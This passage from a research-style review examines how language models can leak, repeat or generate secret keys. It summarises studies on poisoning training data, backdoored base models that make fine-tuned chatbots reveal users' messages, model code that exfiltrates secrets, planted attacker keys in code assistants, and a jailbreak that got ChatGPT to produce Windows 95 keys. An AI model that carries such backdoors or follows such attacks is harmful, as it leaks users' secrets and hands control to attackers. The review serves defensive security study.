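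Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples plus 100 poisoned ones. They counted a question as recovered if the model reproduced it almost word for word. Poisoning raised the share of questions recovered from 2.38% to 8.44% in the best case, but only from 1.19% to 1.28% in the worst. For some models, 50 poisoned examples worked about as well as 100.

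They also tested an attacker who can't submit her own answers and can only type into the company's chatbot, which saves the conversations for training. This attack reached 3.49% in the case where the full attack reached 8.44%. Of these tests, it is the closest to a stranger writing to Larkspur's support address.

These results don't carry over easily to keys. Furukawa and Oprea accepted small differences from the original, down to a similarity score of 0.80 for maths questions, where 1 is an exact match. A maths question with a changed word may still be useful, but a key with one wrong character is usually worthless. A model can also use its knowledge of maths to fill in part of a question, which it can't do for a random key.

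The main tests trained the models on both the questions and the answers. When training adjusted the models only for errors in the answers, fewer questions leaked word for word, but poisoning still increased the leakage in most cases. This fits Schwarzschild and colleagues' finding that a model memorises much less of what it can read in the user's message.

### From short numbers to real keys

The four attacks need different things from the attacker and the model:

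| Study | What the attacker recovers | Poison | What she must know | What she needs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Six-digit numbers | 64 insertions | At least eight tokens before the secret | A probability for every candidate |
| Panda and colleagues | Mostly 12-digit numbers | Usually 10 to 100 records per secret | Very little, but knowing the kind of record helps a lot | Text |
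| Al Mamun and colleagues, data only | Social security and credit card numbers | 100 decoys per secret | The rest of the record and the model's architecture | Text |
| Furukawa and Oprea | Maths and coding questions | 50 to 200 examples in total | The subject of the data | Text |

Some licence keys hold about as much information as the numbers in these tests. A random 12-digit number has 39.9 bits, and the random part of Larkspur's key has 41.4. If letters are no harder to memorise than digits, neural phishing might work on a key of that size, provided it appears in the data more than once.

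Some keys are longer, such as DeepSeek's 35-character API keys. If 30 of those characters are random and come from Larkspur's alphabet, they hold about 155 bits, more than twice as many as the longest numbers Panda and colleagues tested.

Their 20% success rate on a 21-digit number is what we would expect if the model got each digit right about 93% of the time. At that rate, it would print a 35-character key correctly about 7% of the time, and a 108-character Claude key about once in 4,000 attempts. These rough estimates are for a secret that appears twice, and they are probably too high, since the models often got the beginning of a number right and the rest wrong.

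Al Mamun and colleagues' main tests also favour the attacker because they use 20 passes through the data, so the model trains 20 times on a secret that appears only once in the dataset. Furukawa and Oprea used three passes because their models predicted unseen data best at that point and got worse with more. Companies that stop training at a similar point would give a model far fewer chances to memorise a key. Al Mamun and colleagues don't report how well the data-only attack works after three passes.

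An attacker can write suitable poison more easily for API keys than for personal records, because she can base it on the public code for calling a service. But that code doesn't identify any one key, so the poison might make the model memorise keys in general, as in neural phishing, without giving her a way to ask for a particular one.

None of the four studies tested keys that mix letters and digits, keys with a fixed opening, or a dataset in which many real keys come after nearly the same code. Tokenization could also matter, because a mixed key splits into tokens of uneven length, and a decoy that differs from the real key by one character may split quite differently.

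The set-up used by Zhao and colleagues would be good for testing this, because they already know which keys their models trained on. A researcher could add poison to the same data and count how many more keys the models output. There would be more room for an increase with OpenAI keys than with Google keys, because the unpoisoned models already output more than half of the Google keys at the first attempt. An attacker who could guess the surrounding code well enough to get that result might not bother with poison.

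## Can a rigged base model steal keys from someone else's fine-tuning data?

In laboratory tests, a rigged base model can steal keys from someone else's fine-tuning data if the victim also runs code that came with the model. Attacks that use only the model's weights have recovered ordinary messages from private data, but there is little evidence that they can recover random keys.

Suppose Larkspur builds its support chatbot by fine-tuning a downloaded open model on its own computers, then puts the chatbot on its website. The person who published the base model can question the chatbot like anyone else. She rigged the model before Larkspur downloaded it, so unlike an attacker who poisons training text, she doesn't need to get anything into Larkspur's emails.

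The attacker needs to know which chatbots use her model. Many developers name their base model publicly, and if they don't, she can build in a hidden check. Zhang and colleagues trained two models to answer a nonsense phrase with a fixed nonsense reply, then fine-tuned them on other data. Afterwards, one model still gave the reply 99% of the time and the other 81%.

### Weights that store a training example

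Feng and Tramèr turn parts of a model into what they call data traps. A trap exploits the way ordinary training changes a single unit of a neural network. The unit multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total on if it is positive:

output = max(0, w·x + b)

Here x is the input, w is the list of weights and b is the bias. When an example activates the unit, training changes the weights by some number times x, and changes the bias by that same number. If the input is (3, 7) and the number is −0.5, the weights change by −1.5 and −3.5, and the bias by −0.5. Dividing each weight change by the bias change gives back 3 and 7. The supplier knows the starting weights and bias, so she can work out the input from the finished model.

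Later examples would normally change the same weights and blur the stored example. To limit this, Feng and Tramèr choose starting weights so that few examples activate a trap, and the first that does usually deactivates it for the rest of training.

Researchers rebuilt dozens of training examples from models that classify images or text. One was BERT, a language model that is small by current standards. After fine-tuning it to classify questions, they recovered some of the questions almost word for word.

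A trap copies numbers regardless of what they mean, so a random key should be no harder to capture than an ordinary word. But the trap captures whichever example activates it, so a few dozen emails captured from Larkspur's thousands might not include a single key.

The supplier also can't read the weights if the company only offers a chatbot. Using queries alone, Feng and Tramèr recovered training examples only from simple models, such as a small image classifier. They tested only full fine-tuning, in which the victim adjusts all the weights, whereas many companies save money by training a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA). The traps reduced accuracy. A trap that failed to shut could also ruin the model, and the published results come from runs in which this didn't happen.

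### Teaching a model to repeat private messages

Zhang and colleagues' attack needs only ordinary queries and exploits a common way of fine-tuning chatbots, in which the model learns to predict users' messages as well as the replies. They used a version of TRL, a popular training toolkit from Hugging Face, in which this was the default. The model memorises some of the messages, but a chatbot writes only replies, so a stranger can't easily get the messages out.

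The backdoor makes the model reply with messages it remembers from training. Before releasing the model, the supplier trains it on a special instruction that names an opening word, such as "What". The correct reply is a message from the supplier's own training data that starts with that word, or a refusal if there is no such message. When the victim later fine-tunes the model, it learns the victim's messages, and the same instruction now makes it output those instead of the supplier's.

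Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation by comparing the words the model predicted after "Please" when it answered the instruction with those it predicted when it continued a user's message. The difference, which would be zero for identical predictions, was 0.61 in a model without the backdoor and 0.11 in one with it.

The tests covered four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. The victim's data consisted of 5,000 messages, either general requests or a mixture of general and financial ones. Almost none were in the attacker's own data. The attacker tried up to 300 common opening words and drew 2,000 answers for each word that seemed to begin messages in the victim's data.

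The attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the messages exactly. This rose to 94.9% when she knew every opening word and how many messages began with it. The backdoored models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so the victim would have had no obvious reason to suspect them.

The attacker had slightly more help than a stranger would, because the list of common opening words came partly from one of the two datasets under attack. This probably made little difference. In a smaller test, the attack recovered 39.6% of the messages when it used opening words, and a version that didn't use them recovered 41.3%.

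It matters much more whether the victim trains the model on users' messages at all. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model only on the replies, it could no longer reproduce the messages.

For Larkspur, this means a key is most exposed if a customer quoted it in an email. A key in Larkspur's reply might also be at risk, because the attacker could recover the customer's message and send it to the chatbot, which might then give the original reply. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this on keys.

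### Other researchers recovered far less

Furukawa and Oprea ran the same attack in 2026 to compare it with their own, which poisons the fine-tuning data. Their results were much lower:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Furukawa and Oprea |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the victim's data | 5 | 3 |
| Answers drawn | 2,000 per opening word | 100 per prompt on average |
| What counts as recovered | An exact copy | An almost exact copy |
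| Messages recovered | Up to 76.3% | 0.2% to 5.7% |

In six of twelve comparisons, the backdoored model leaked no more than a clean model, one that had never had a backdoor. Some of these comparisons may understate the backdoor's effect, because Furukawa and Oprea asked the clean models for questions on particular topics, which worked better than asking by opening word. When they asked the clean models by opening word too, the backdoored model leaked more in three of the four cases they report.

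The smaller number of answers must explain part of the gap. On one model, Furukawa and Oprea's own attack recovered 6.5% of the questions with the usual number of answers and 19.3% with ten times as many. But the backdoor recovered less than their attack at every number of answers they tried. The number of passes probably mattered too, since Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoored model reproduced messages more accurately after more passes.

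Length is a weaker explanation. The maths and coding questions averaged 64 and 170 tokens, which makes them hard to copy exactly, but the attack also did badly on financial messages that averaged 12. Furukawa and Oprea also had less reason to tune a rival attack than its inventors did.

A non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found no other attempt to repeat the results on ordinary messages, so the 76.3% is best treated as what a patient attacker might get under good conditions. The attacker would also have to avoid notice while sending 100,000 queries, enough to draw 2,000 answers for each of 50 opening words.

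### Code that comes with the model

Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face need code from their supplier to run. They also cite a 2026 count of model repositories with code that runs automatically, which totalled more than 45,000 across five platforms.

The idea of stealing data through code predates today's chatbots. Feng and Tramèr cite a 2017 study in which tampered training code made a model leak its training data. Li and colleagues hide their attack in the code that defines the model, so victims can be exposed even if they write all their own training scripts.

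Made-up secrets were planted in three datasets, and a Llama model with 3 billion weights was fine-tuned on each. A secret counted as recovered only if every character was right and so was the check code that came with it.

| Fine-tuning data | Planted secrets (approximate) | Main kinds of secret | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | 170 | API keys, cloud access keys, database logins, login tokens | 98.38% |
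| Medical questions | 400 | Phone numbers and email addresses | 100% |
| Business emails | 850 | Phone numbers and email addresses | 99.08% |

The first version of the paper had placeholders in several results tables. The figures here come from a later version with completed tables.

The programming tasks provide the best evidence on keys. Some of the planted API keys had 48 random characters, more than twice the length of the longest numbers that Panda and colleagues recovered by poisoning training text. The attack missed about three of the 170 secrets. It also recovered more than 98% of the secrets from three larger models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights.

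It needs few queries as well. By Li and colleagues' calculation, an attacker could collect about 850 secrets with fewer than 900 queries.

The attack worked less well when the training text contained many more secrets. In the usual setup, secrets made up 0.37% of the text. When they made up 0.82% of the medical data, the 3-billion-weight model revealed only 17% of them, and an 8-billion-weight model revealed 47%.

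The attacker also has to decide in advance which formats to look for. In tests on real emails, the search found at least 95% of the passwords and other credentials, but about two-thirds or more of the passages it marked as credentials were something else. A real attacker could probably discard many of these false matches by checking their format.

### Why random keys are harder to capture

Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none of the planted secrets on the same three datasets. Li and colleagues also name BadEdit, another attack that changes only the weights, as a comparison, but they report no score for it in their main results.

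Attacks that use a rigged base model to steal fine-tuning data struggle with keys because keys are random, they are a tiny part of the data, and the attacker can't easily tell a real key from an invented one.

An ordinary sentence gets easier to complete as it goes on. After "How do I move my licence to a new", for example, the next word is probably "computer". Zhang and colleagues found that their models made most of their mistakes in the first few tokens of a message. A random key doesn't get easier to complete in this way, because its second half can't be predicted from its first.

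Prompting the model with a message's opening words is also a poor way to extract a key, because the key is often in the middle of the message. The attacker would have to get the model to reproduce everything before the key without drifting into a different message.

However, a score of zero doesn't prove that keys are safe from attacks through weights. The models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned gave out many of their keys even without a backdoor, so a model can memorise random keys during fine-tuning if they are common enough in the data.

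The test may also have been unfair to Zhang and colleagues' method. Li and colleagues put the secrets only in the input of each training example, and they don't report whether the model was trained on the inputs. If it was trained only on the replies, the method could not have worked. Li and colleagues also didn't test Feng and Tramèr's traps, which don't rely on predictable text. A fairer test would train the model on the whole of each example and report how many complete messages the method recovered, both with and without keys.

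### What "local" training protects

Li and colleagues warn that "local training is not a trust boundary." Their attack works even if a company trains on its own computers with no internet connection, because the data leaves later, in the chatbot's answers. The company may wrongly conclude that its emails are private because it kept them away from outside services.

If only the company's own staff can use the chatbot, the supplier needs another way to access it. Data traps are a more practical threat if the company publishes the fine-tuned weights, because the supplier can then read them directly.

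Refusing to run a supplier's code blocks Li and colleagues' attack but doesn't protect against poisoned weights. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, explains that the SafeTensors file format stops attackers from hiding harmful programs in a weights file but does nothing about harmful behaviour in the model. The survey also reports that model-sharing platforms have no common standard for checking that a model is intact.

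The company may also be wrong about what is in its data. Li and colleagues cite South Korea's privacy regulator, which reported in 2024 that it had inspected six AI providers and found national ID and credit card numbers in their training data. They also cite Canadian regulators, who found in a 2026 investigation that conversations OpenAI had used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained sensitive information despite filtering and human review. Neither example concerns licence keys, but a small firm like Larkspur is unlikely to check its old emails more thoroughly than OpenAI checked those conversations.

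## Can an attacker plant a key for a model to repeat?

An attacker can plant a key for a model to repeat if they can add text to its fine-tuning data. Lin and colleagues made a small model print random keys of up to 100 characters this way. The evidence for pretraining data is less direct. Researchers have planted gibberish, a fixed command and short random strings in it, but none of them planted a full-length key and then checked whether the finished chatbot printed it.

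Planting a key should be easier than stealing one. The attacker already knows the string, so she can publish as many copies as she likes and choose the text around them.

### Why plant a key?

A software pirate would gain little from making chatbots hand out a stolen licence key, because people who want pirated keys can already find them online. If the vendor checks keys on a server, it would also see thousands of activations with the same key and cancel it.

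The owner of a text might plant a key in it to detect whether a model trained on it. For example, Larkspur could put a sentence with a made-up licence key in its online manual. If a chatbot later completes that sentence with the key, it almost certainly trained on the manual or a copy of it, because a blind guess has one chance in 2.8 trillion of being right. The planted key is a canary used to trace data instead of to measure memorisation.

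An attacker who wants other people's data has a better option, which is to plant a key to an account that she controls.

### A key to the attacker's account

Suppose a company called Pellow runs a crash-reporting service. When a customer's program crashes, it sends Pellow a report and an API key, and Pellow uses the key to file the report in the right account. The attacker opens an account and publishes tutorials and sample programs for Pellow's service. She puts her own live key in the samples, where honest ones have a placeholder.

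A code model trains on these pages. Months later, a programmer at Larkspur asks a coding assistant to add crash reporting to the drawing program, and the assistant writes the code with the attacker's key in it.

If the assistant had invented a key, Pellow would have rejected it and the programmer would have got a real one. The attacker's key works, so there is no error message. Crash reports from Larkspur's customers now go to her account, with whatever the program puts in them, such as file names, email addresses or licence keys. If Pellow's service also sends settings back to the program, she may be able to change how it behaves.

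Several things could stop her. The programmer will probably look for the reports in Larkspur's own account and find none. A colleague reviewing the code may notice the key, or a secret scanner may flag it. Once someone reports the key, Pellow can cancel it. The attack would therefore work best with a service whose reports people rarely read.

She also has to compete with Pellow's real documentation. If thousands of genuine examples contain a placeholder, the model will usually write the placeholder, so a little-known service makes a better target.

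The fixed encryption key in Lin and colleagues' example avoids some of these problems. No company issued the key, so none can cancel it. The program also encrypts and decrypts correctly, so nothing seems to be missing.

### How much poison is needed?

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining up to that point. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random, and the researchers trained three models for each combination.

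Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers added the trigger to new passages and measured how unpredictable the model's output became.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they needed no more poisoned documents. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control a fixed share of a growing dataset.

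The planted behaviour was gibberish, not a key. Any random output counted as a success, so the models never had to memorise a particular string. The study therefore doesn't show whether planting a key would take more or fewer poisoned documents. It might take more because every character has to be right, or fewer because 250 documents with the same key would repeat one string 250 times, whereas each gibberish passage was different.

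The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when the researchers trained a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests. The pattern is therefore not specific to gibberish, but the figure of 250 may be. A follow-up, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), also tests gibberish and language switching, so it doesn't answer the question for keys either.

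### A fixed command, the closest test so far

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests something closer to a planted key, because the model had to output a fixed command containing the attacker's web address. The command downloads and runs a script from that address, so an AI agent that runs the command gives the attacker control of the computer.

The researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to make it an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands. They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, and such a path could already exist on the victim's computer.

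The table shows how often the finished agent printed the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (billion weights) | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the poisoned models printed the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did as well as clean models on standard tests.

The style of the poison made a large difference. The results in the table come from ordinary-looking documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that describe the command as normal practice. When the researchers instead used sample conversations in which an assistant gives the command, the largest model's rates fell to 3.2% for file paths and zero for the rare string. They suggest that a model retains learned facts more firmly than a habit of replying in a certain way. If so, the fake tutorials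 in the Pellow example would be a good choice of poison, and a programmer's ordinary request to set up the service would be the trigger.

However, 0.1% of this dataset is about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the model printed the command for only 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 longer documents that reliably caused gibberish. Teaching a model to repeat a fixed string may therefore take much more poisoned text than teaching it to produce gibberish.

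The comparison is imperfect because the researchers measured the command after further training and the gibberish straight after pretraining. They also didn't try smaller amounts of poison with the file-path trigger, which worked far better at 0.1%. A random key could be harder to plant than the command, because much of the command is made up of standard words that are common in training data.

### Planting a string that is absent from the data

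In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models secret responses that never appeared in their training text. They wanted to help a dataset's owner prove that a developer had trained a model on it, even if the developer stops the model from repeating its training data word for word.

The method uses the fact that every piece of training text pushes a model's weights in a particular direction. Bouaziz and colleagues calculate the direction that would teach the model the secret response, then search for other text that pushes the weights the same way. They score each candidate text as follows:

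match = cos(g_secret, g_poison)

Here g_secret is the gradient (the direction of the push) for the secret, and g_poison is the gradient for the candidate text. A score of 1 means the two directions are the same. To run this search, the owner needs a similar model that splits text into tokens the same way the target does.

They then trained new models, with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights, on data containing the best candidates. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens let the owner detect the secret with near certainty.

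Although the secret responses were only one, five or ten tokens long, five tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of about 49,000 hold 78 bits, more than Larkspur's key. But the test was lenient, because a token counted as correct if it was among the model's 20 most likely choices, which would happen by chance about once in 2,500 tokens.

In the strongest result, the owner checked four secrets of five tokens each, and the odds of a match that good by chance were about 1 in 10⁵⁵. By the paper's formula, this is consistent with about 17 of the 20 tokens being on the model's lists. That is overwhelming evidence that the model trained on the poison, but it doesn't mean the model would usually print a whole response. If a model chose each correct token half the time, it would produce a complete ten-token response about once in 1,000 attempts.

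Plain canaries worked better than the crafted poison, but they are easier to block because a developer can stop the model from printing any string that appears in its training data. The crafted poison gets round that filter but reads like a jumble of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier marked all of it as low quality. An attacker who just wants a model to repeat her key would probably do better with readable tutorials.

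In *PoisonedParrot*, Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) found a way to split up a string while keeping the poison readable. They took a 32-word passage from a copyrighted book, cut it into overlapping runs of a few words, and had a language model write an ordinary paragraph around each run, so no poisoned paragraph contained the whole passage.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B on about 40,000 short texts. About 2% of these, or roughly 800, were poison for one passage. The researchers then gave the model the first quarter of the passage, generated 10,000 continuations and kept the best. The best one resembled the real text about as closely as the output of a model trained on 30 exact copies. The scores measured resemblance, not exact copying.

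An attacker could try cutting a key into overlapping pieces, so that a filter for whole keys finds nothing. But a random key has no grammar or meaning to help the model put it back together. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues didn't test random strings. They also describe a defence, ParrotTrap, which looks for texts that share many short phrases with others. It removed over 85% of the more effective poison, but also up to 20% of the clean texts.

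Their attack also weakens planted text as evidence in a dispute. They made four common tests for training data just strict enough not to flag the copyrighted passage. On a clean model, the tests still identified 72% to 90% of the real training texts. On the most heavily affected model, they identified only 2% to 9%, because the passage now looked more like training data than nearly all the real training texts did. If a chatbot recites Larkspur's made-up key, the developer could argue that it never copied the manual and that someone planted the key elsewhere on the web.

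### Code assistants and a real scam

The closest real case involves a web address instead of a key. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a man asked ChatGPT in November 2024 for a program to buy a cryptocurrency on a particular trading platform. The code ChatGPT wrote sent his digital wallet's private key to a scam service, and he lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it.

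The scammers had spread documentation for their service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers use. The trading platform had no official API for trading, so there were few genuine instructions to compete with theirs. The case is much like the Pellow example, except that the planted string was an address. It is unclear whether the scammers meant to influence AI models or just the people who read those sites. Chen and colleagues don't trace the address to a particular training set.

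To measure how common the problem is, they also collected known scam pages, had language models turn them into ordinary programming requests, and gave the requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3. On average, 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. They then took 1,377 requests for which all four models had produced malicious addresses and gave them to seven models released in 2025, which did the same for between 12.9% and 47.3% of them.

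Both tests overstate the risk in everyday programming, because the requests came from scam pages, and 342 of the 1,377 requests named a scam site. A model can also guess an address made of ordinary words without having memorised it, which is practically impossible with a random key. The tests are still good evidence that commercial models repeat harmful strings that outsiders have put on the web.

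In other studies of code assistants, the attacker plants bad habits instead of fixed strings. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes a model that writes insecure code only when the programmer's code follows a certain formatting style, so the victim sets off the backdoor without typing anything unusual. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), the poison came from users' feedback on a model's answers, and the model then preferred code that skips a security check in 53% of choices between two answers. Someone who can only rate a chatbot's answers might therefore have some influence over it, though getting a model to favour one of two options is much easier than teaching it a random key.

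An attacker may not need to poison the training data. In *ImportSnare* (2025), researchers altered documentation that Microsoft's Copilot read while answering a question, and Copilot suggested a malicious software package. A key planted in such a page could reach users immediately, but only when the assistant reads that page.

### Getting planted text into a dataset

In 2023, the best-known routes into large datasets were expired web domains and Wikipedia. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten datasets that listed the web addresses of images but didn't store the images. Some of the domains in those addresses had expired and were for sale. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of them to replace 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets.

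With Wikipedia, the attacker edits an article just before the site takes one of its regular snapshots. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the edit stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none.

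These routes are less useful for planting a key today. Six of the ten datasets now publish a digital fingerprint of each image, so a downloader can tell if someone has replaced it. The attack on expired domains changed only the images, not their captions, so it was never a good way to plant text. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset, and about 97% of the documents available for it come from Common Crawl. An attacker now has more reason to target ordinary web pages.

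One way to do that is to post comments on other people's sites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many such comments would reach a training set. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the attack on saved copies of pages. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of the planted comments were still there after software had extracted the text, and 5.5% of those got through Dolma 3's filters:

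0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed, so an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would need about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

The estimate may be too favourable to the attacker. In a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. If the attacker can use only those pages, she needs more than 800,000 attempts. The planted comments also averaged about 38 words, whereas the documents in the gibberish study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not have the same effect.

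Planting an API key is easier, because the attacker can upload her own code to GitHub, as the cryptocurrency scammers did. Her key would have to get past any filter that removes secrets from code, but Ayrey scanned public code datasets and found many live keys still in them.

### Does a planted key survive later training?

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how often several kinds of poison survive this rewriting. Ordinary claims, such as that one company's product is better than another's, survived in 65% of documents. A meaningless trigger word survived in 6.7%, and random characters in only 1.2%.

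A planted key is random too, so rewriting could remove most copies. But a key whose sentence gives it a clear purpose might survive more often than random characters without one, because a careful rewriter would have a reason to keep it. Nobody seems to have tested this, or what happens to keys inside program code when the code is rewritten.

Clean training after the poisoning can also weaken a backdoor. In the 250-document study, the language-switching backdoor slowly faded as training continued on clean text. The study didn't test the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a chatbot.

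An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then trained the models to be helpful and safe. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect, including one that made the models repeat their private instructions. The attack that failed was meant to make the models answer harmful requests, which the safety training specifically teaches them to refuse. The attack that made the models produce gibberish still worked after this training even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

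Later results differ on whether clean training removes planted behaviour. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, and their largest model then favoured that company 19 percentage points more often. Less than 3 points of that increase remained after clean fine-tuning, and larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor that had made models answer harmful requests. But the fixed command in *Agentic Backdoors* survived the same type of training almost unchanged, and larger models retained it better.

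A possible explanation is that later training mostly removes behaviour that it corrects directly. Safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, but few that correct a particular command or key. If that is right, a planted key would probably survive ordinary safety training. The developer would be more likely to remove it by fine-tuning the model on clean code for the same service, with a placeholder in place of the attacker's key.

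## Can a model generate new keys that work?

A model can generate a new key that works if the program checks only the key's format, or a simple rule that someone has told the model. It has practically no chance if the vendor signs its keys properly or checks them against a long enough list of issued keys. In practice, a bigger problem may be that people and coding tools rely on models to make up new secrets, which other people can often guess.

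### What makes a key valid

Suppose the first version of Larkspur's drawing program accepted any six digits after "LARK-". Anyone who knew the format could make up a working key, and so could a model that had seen a few examples.

Larkspur then added a check digit to catch typing mistakes. The program adds up the six digits, and the last digit of the total becomes the seventh digit of the key. For 407319 the total is 24, so the full key is LARK-4073194. If a customer mistypes one digit, the sum no longer matches and the program rejects the key. Only one check digit is correct for any six digits, so one in ten random seven-digit strings passes, but someone who knows the rule can generate keys that always pass.

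The rule is easy to find in some programs. *Hacker challenge* (2009), a blog post by a programmer who takes licence checks apart as a hobby, describes a common design in which the program uses its own key generator to work out the correct key, then compares that key with what the user typed.

A digital signature avoids this weakness. The vendor uses a secret number, called a private key, to calculate a signature for each customer's serial number. The licence key contains the serial number and the signature. The program contains a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them, so taking the program apart doesn't show anyone how to make new licence keys. A pirate could still remove the check from her copy. The signature may also be weak if the vendor shortened it so that customers could type it.

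The vendor can also keep a database of the keys it has issued and reject all others. The odds of guessing one then depend on the key's length. Windows XP keys have 25 characters drawn from a set of 24 letters and digits, according to TecChannel's *Inside Windows Product Activation*. That allows:

24²⁵ ≈ 3.2 × 10³⁴ possible keys

If a vendor had issued a billion keys in this format, a random string would match one of them with a probability of 10⁹ ÷ (3.2 × 10³⁴), or about 3 × 10⁻²⁶. An attacker making a trillion guesses a second would need about a million years on average to find one. Larkspur's current keys are much easier to guess because they have only eight random characters. If the company has sold 10,000 copies, about one random string in 280 million is a real key.

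| What the vendor checks | Share of random strings that pass | What a model could learn from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | All | The format |
| One check digit | 1 in 10 | Sometimes the rule, but with difficulty |
| Digital signature | Practically none | The layout, but not how to sign |
| List of a billion issued 25-character keys | About 3 in 10²⁶ | Only issued keys that it memorises |

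### The Windows 95 experiment

In 2023, a YouTuber called Enderman got ChatGPT to write keys that Windows 95 accepted. ChatGPT refused when he asked for keys directly, according to Tom's Hardware's *YouTuber Tricks ChatGPT Into Generating Windows 95 Keys*. He then described the layout of a key and asked for lines of text that fitted it. The technology site Gizmodo reports that he settled on a prompt after a few dozen attempts, and that about one key in 30 worked.

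ChatGPT got the structure of the keys from Enderman rather than discovering it. People had known the structure for years, as Windows Central's *ChatGPT tricked into generating a working key for Windows 95* points out. Damaged Cybernetics' *Microsoft CD Key Authentication Revealed!* (1996) had explained the check online, and its author wrote that Microsoft understood the weakness.

The check was weak because it ran on the user's own computer and relied on simple arithmetic. Its main test was whether a group of digits added up to a multiple of seven, which random digits do about one time in seven. ChatGPT's success rate was therefore lower than random digits would have achieved in an otherwise correct layout. Blake, who covered the experiment for Digital Trends, blames ChatGPT's faulty arithmetic. If the rate is accurate, that can't be the whole explanation, because even random sums would pass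 more often. ChatGPT may also have got other parts of the layout wrong.

A current model could do much better by writing and running a short program that applies the rule. But a user who knows the rule could write that program without a model. The trick also wouldn't work on the many applications that now check keys over the internet, as gHacks' *ChatGPT can be tricked into generating valid activation keys* notes.

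### Can a model work out the rule from examples?

A model could in theory learn a check rule just from seeing many valid keys, but ordinary training is poorly suited to this. If one of the six digits in Larkspur's old key is hidden, all ten check digits are still equally likely, so a model that has learned to use only five of the digits predicts the check digit no better than one that has learned nothing. Training can't approach the rule step by step, because a partly correct rule doesn't reduce the loss.

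Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, tested this with the Luhn rule, a checksum for card numbers that doubles every other digit before adding all the digits up. They trained small neural networks on 10.2 million examples of valid and invalid numbers. The networks classified 49.3% to 51.0% of new numbers correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The same kind of training taught other networks to check completed Sudoku grids perfectly, so it can teach some exact rules.

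Parity is a simpler checksum that records only whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that simple networks trained by a standard method fail to learn parity once the strings are long enough. Neither study tested transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, so both are indirect evidence about chatbots.

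Behjati, Arisholm and colleagues (2024) got a similar result in *Synthetic Test Data Generation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, where they trained a text-generating network on 141,570 artificial records from a test system for Norway's National Registry. Each record began with an 11-digit identity number that contained a date of birth and ended in two check digits. The network generated 20,772 different identity numbers. Almost all contained a possible date, but only 169 had the right check digits. Random guessing would get both digits right about once in 121 attempts, or 172 times in total. The network had therefore learned the format but apparently nothing about the rule for the check digits. It had fewer than a million weights, so a modern model might do better.

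Other results suggest that the training method matters. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), 104,000 labelled samples were enough to learn the checksum rule for EAN barcodes perfectly, though 10,000 were too few. An agent trained only by rewards showed no sign of learning it. The *TRAP* results discussed earlier also suggest a limit, since models never worked out the hardest codes for invented job applicants who weren't in their training data.

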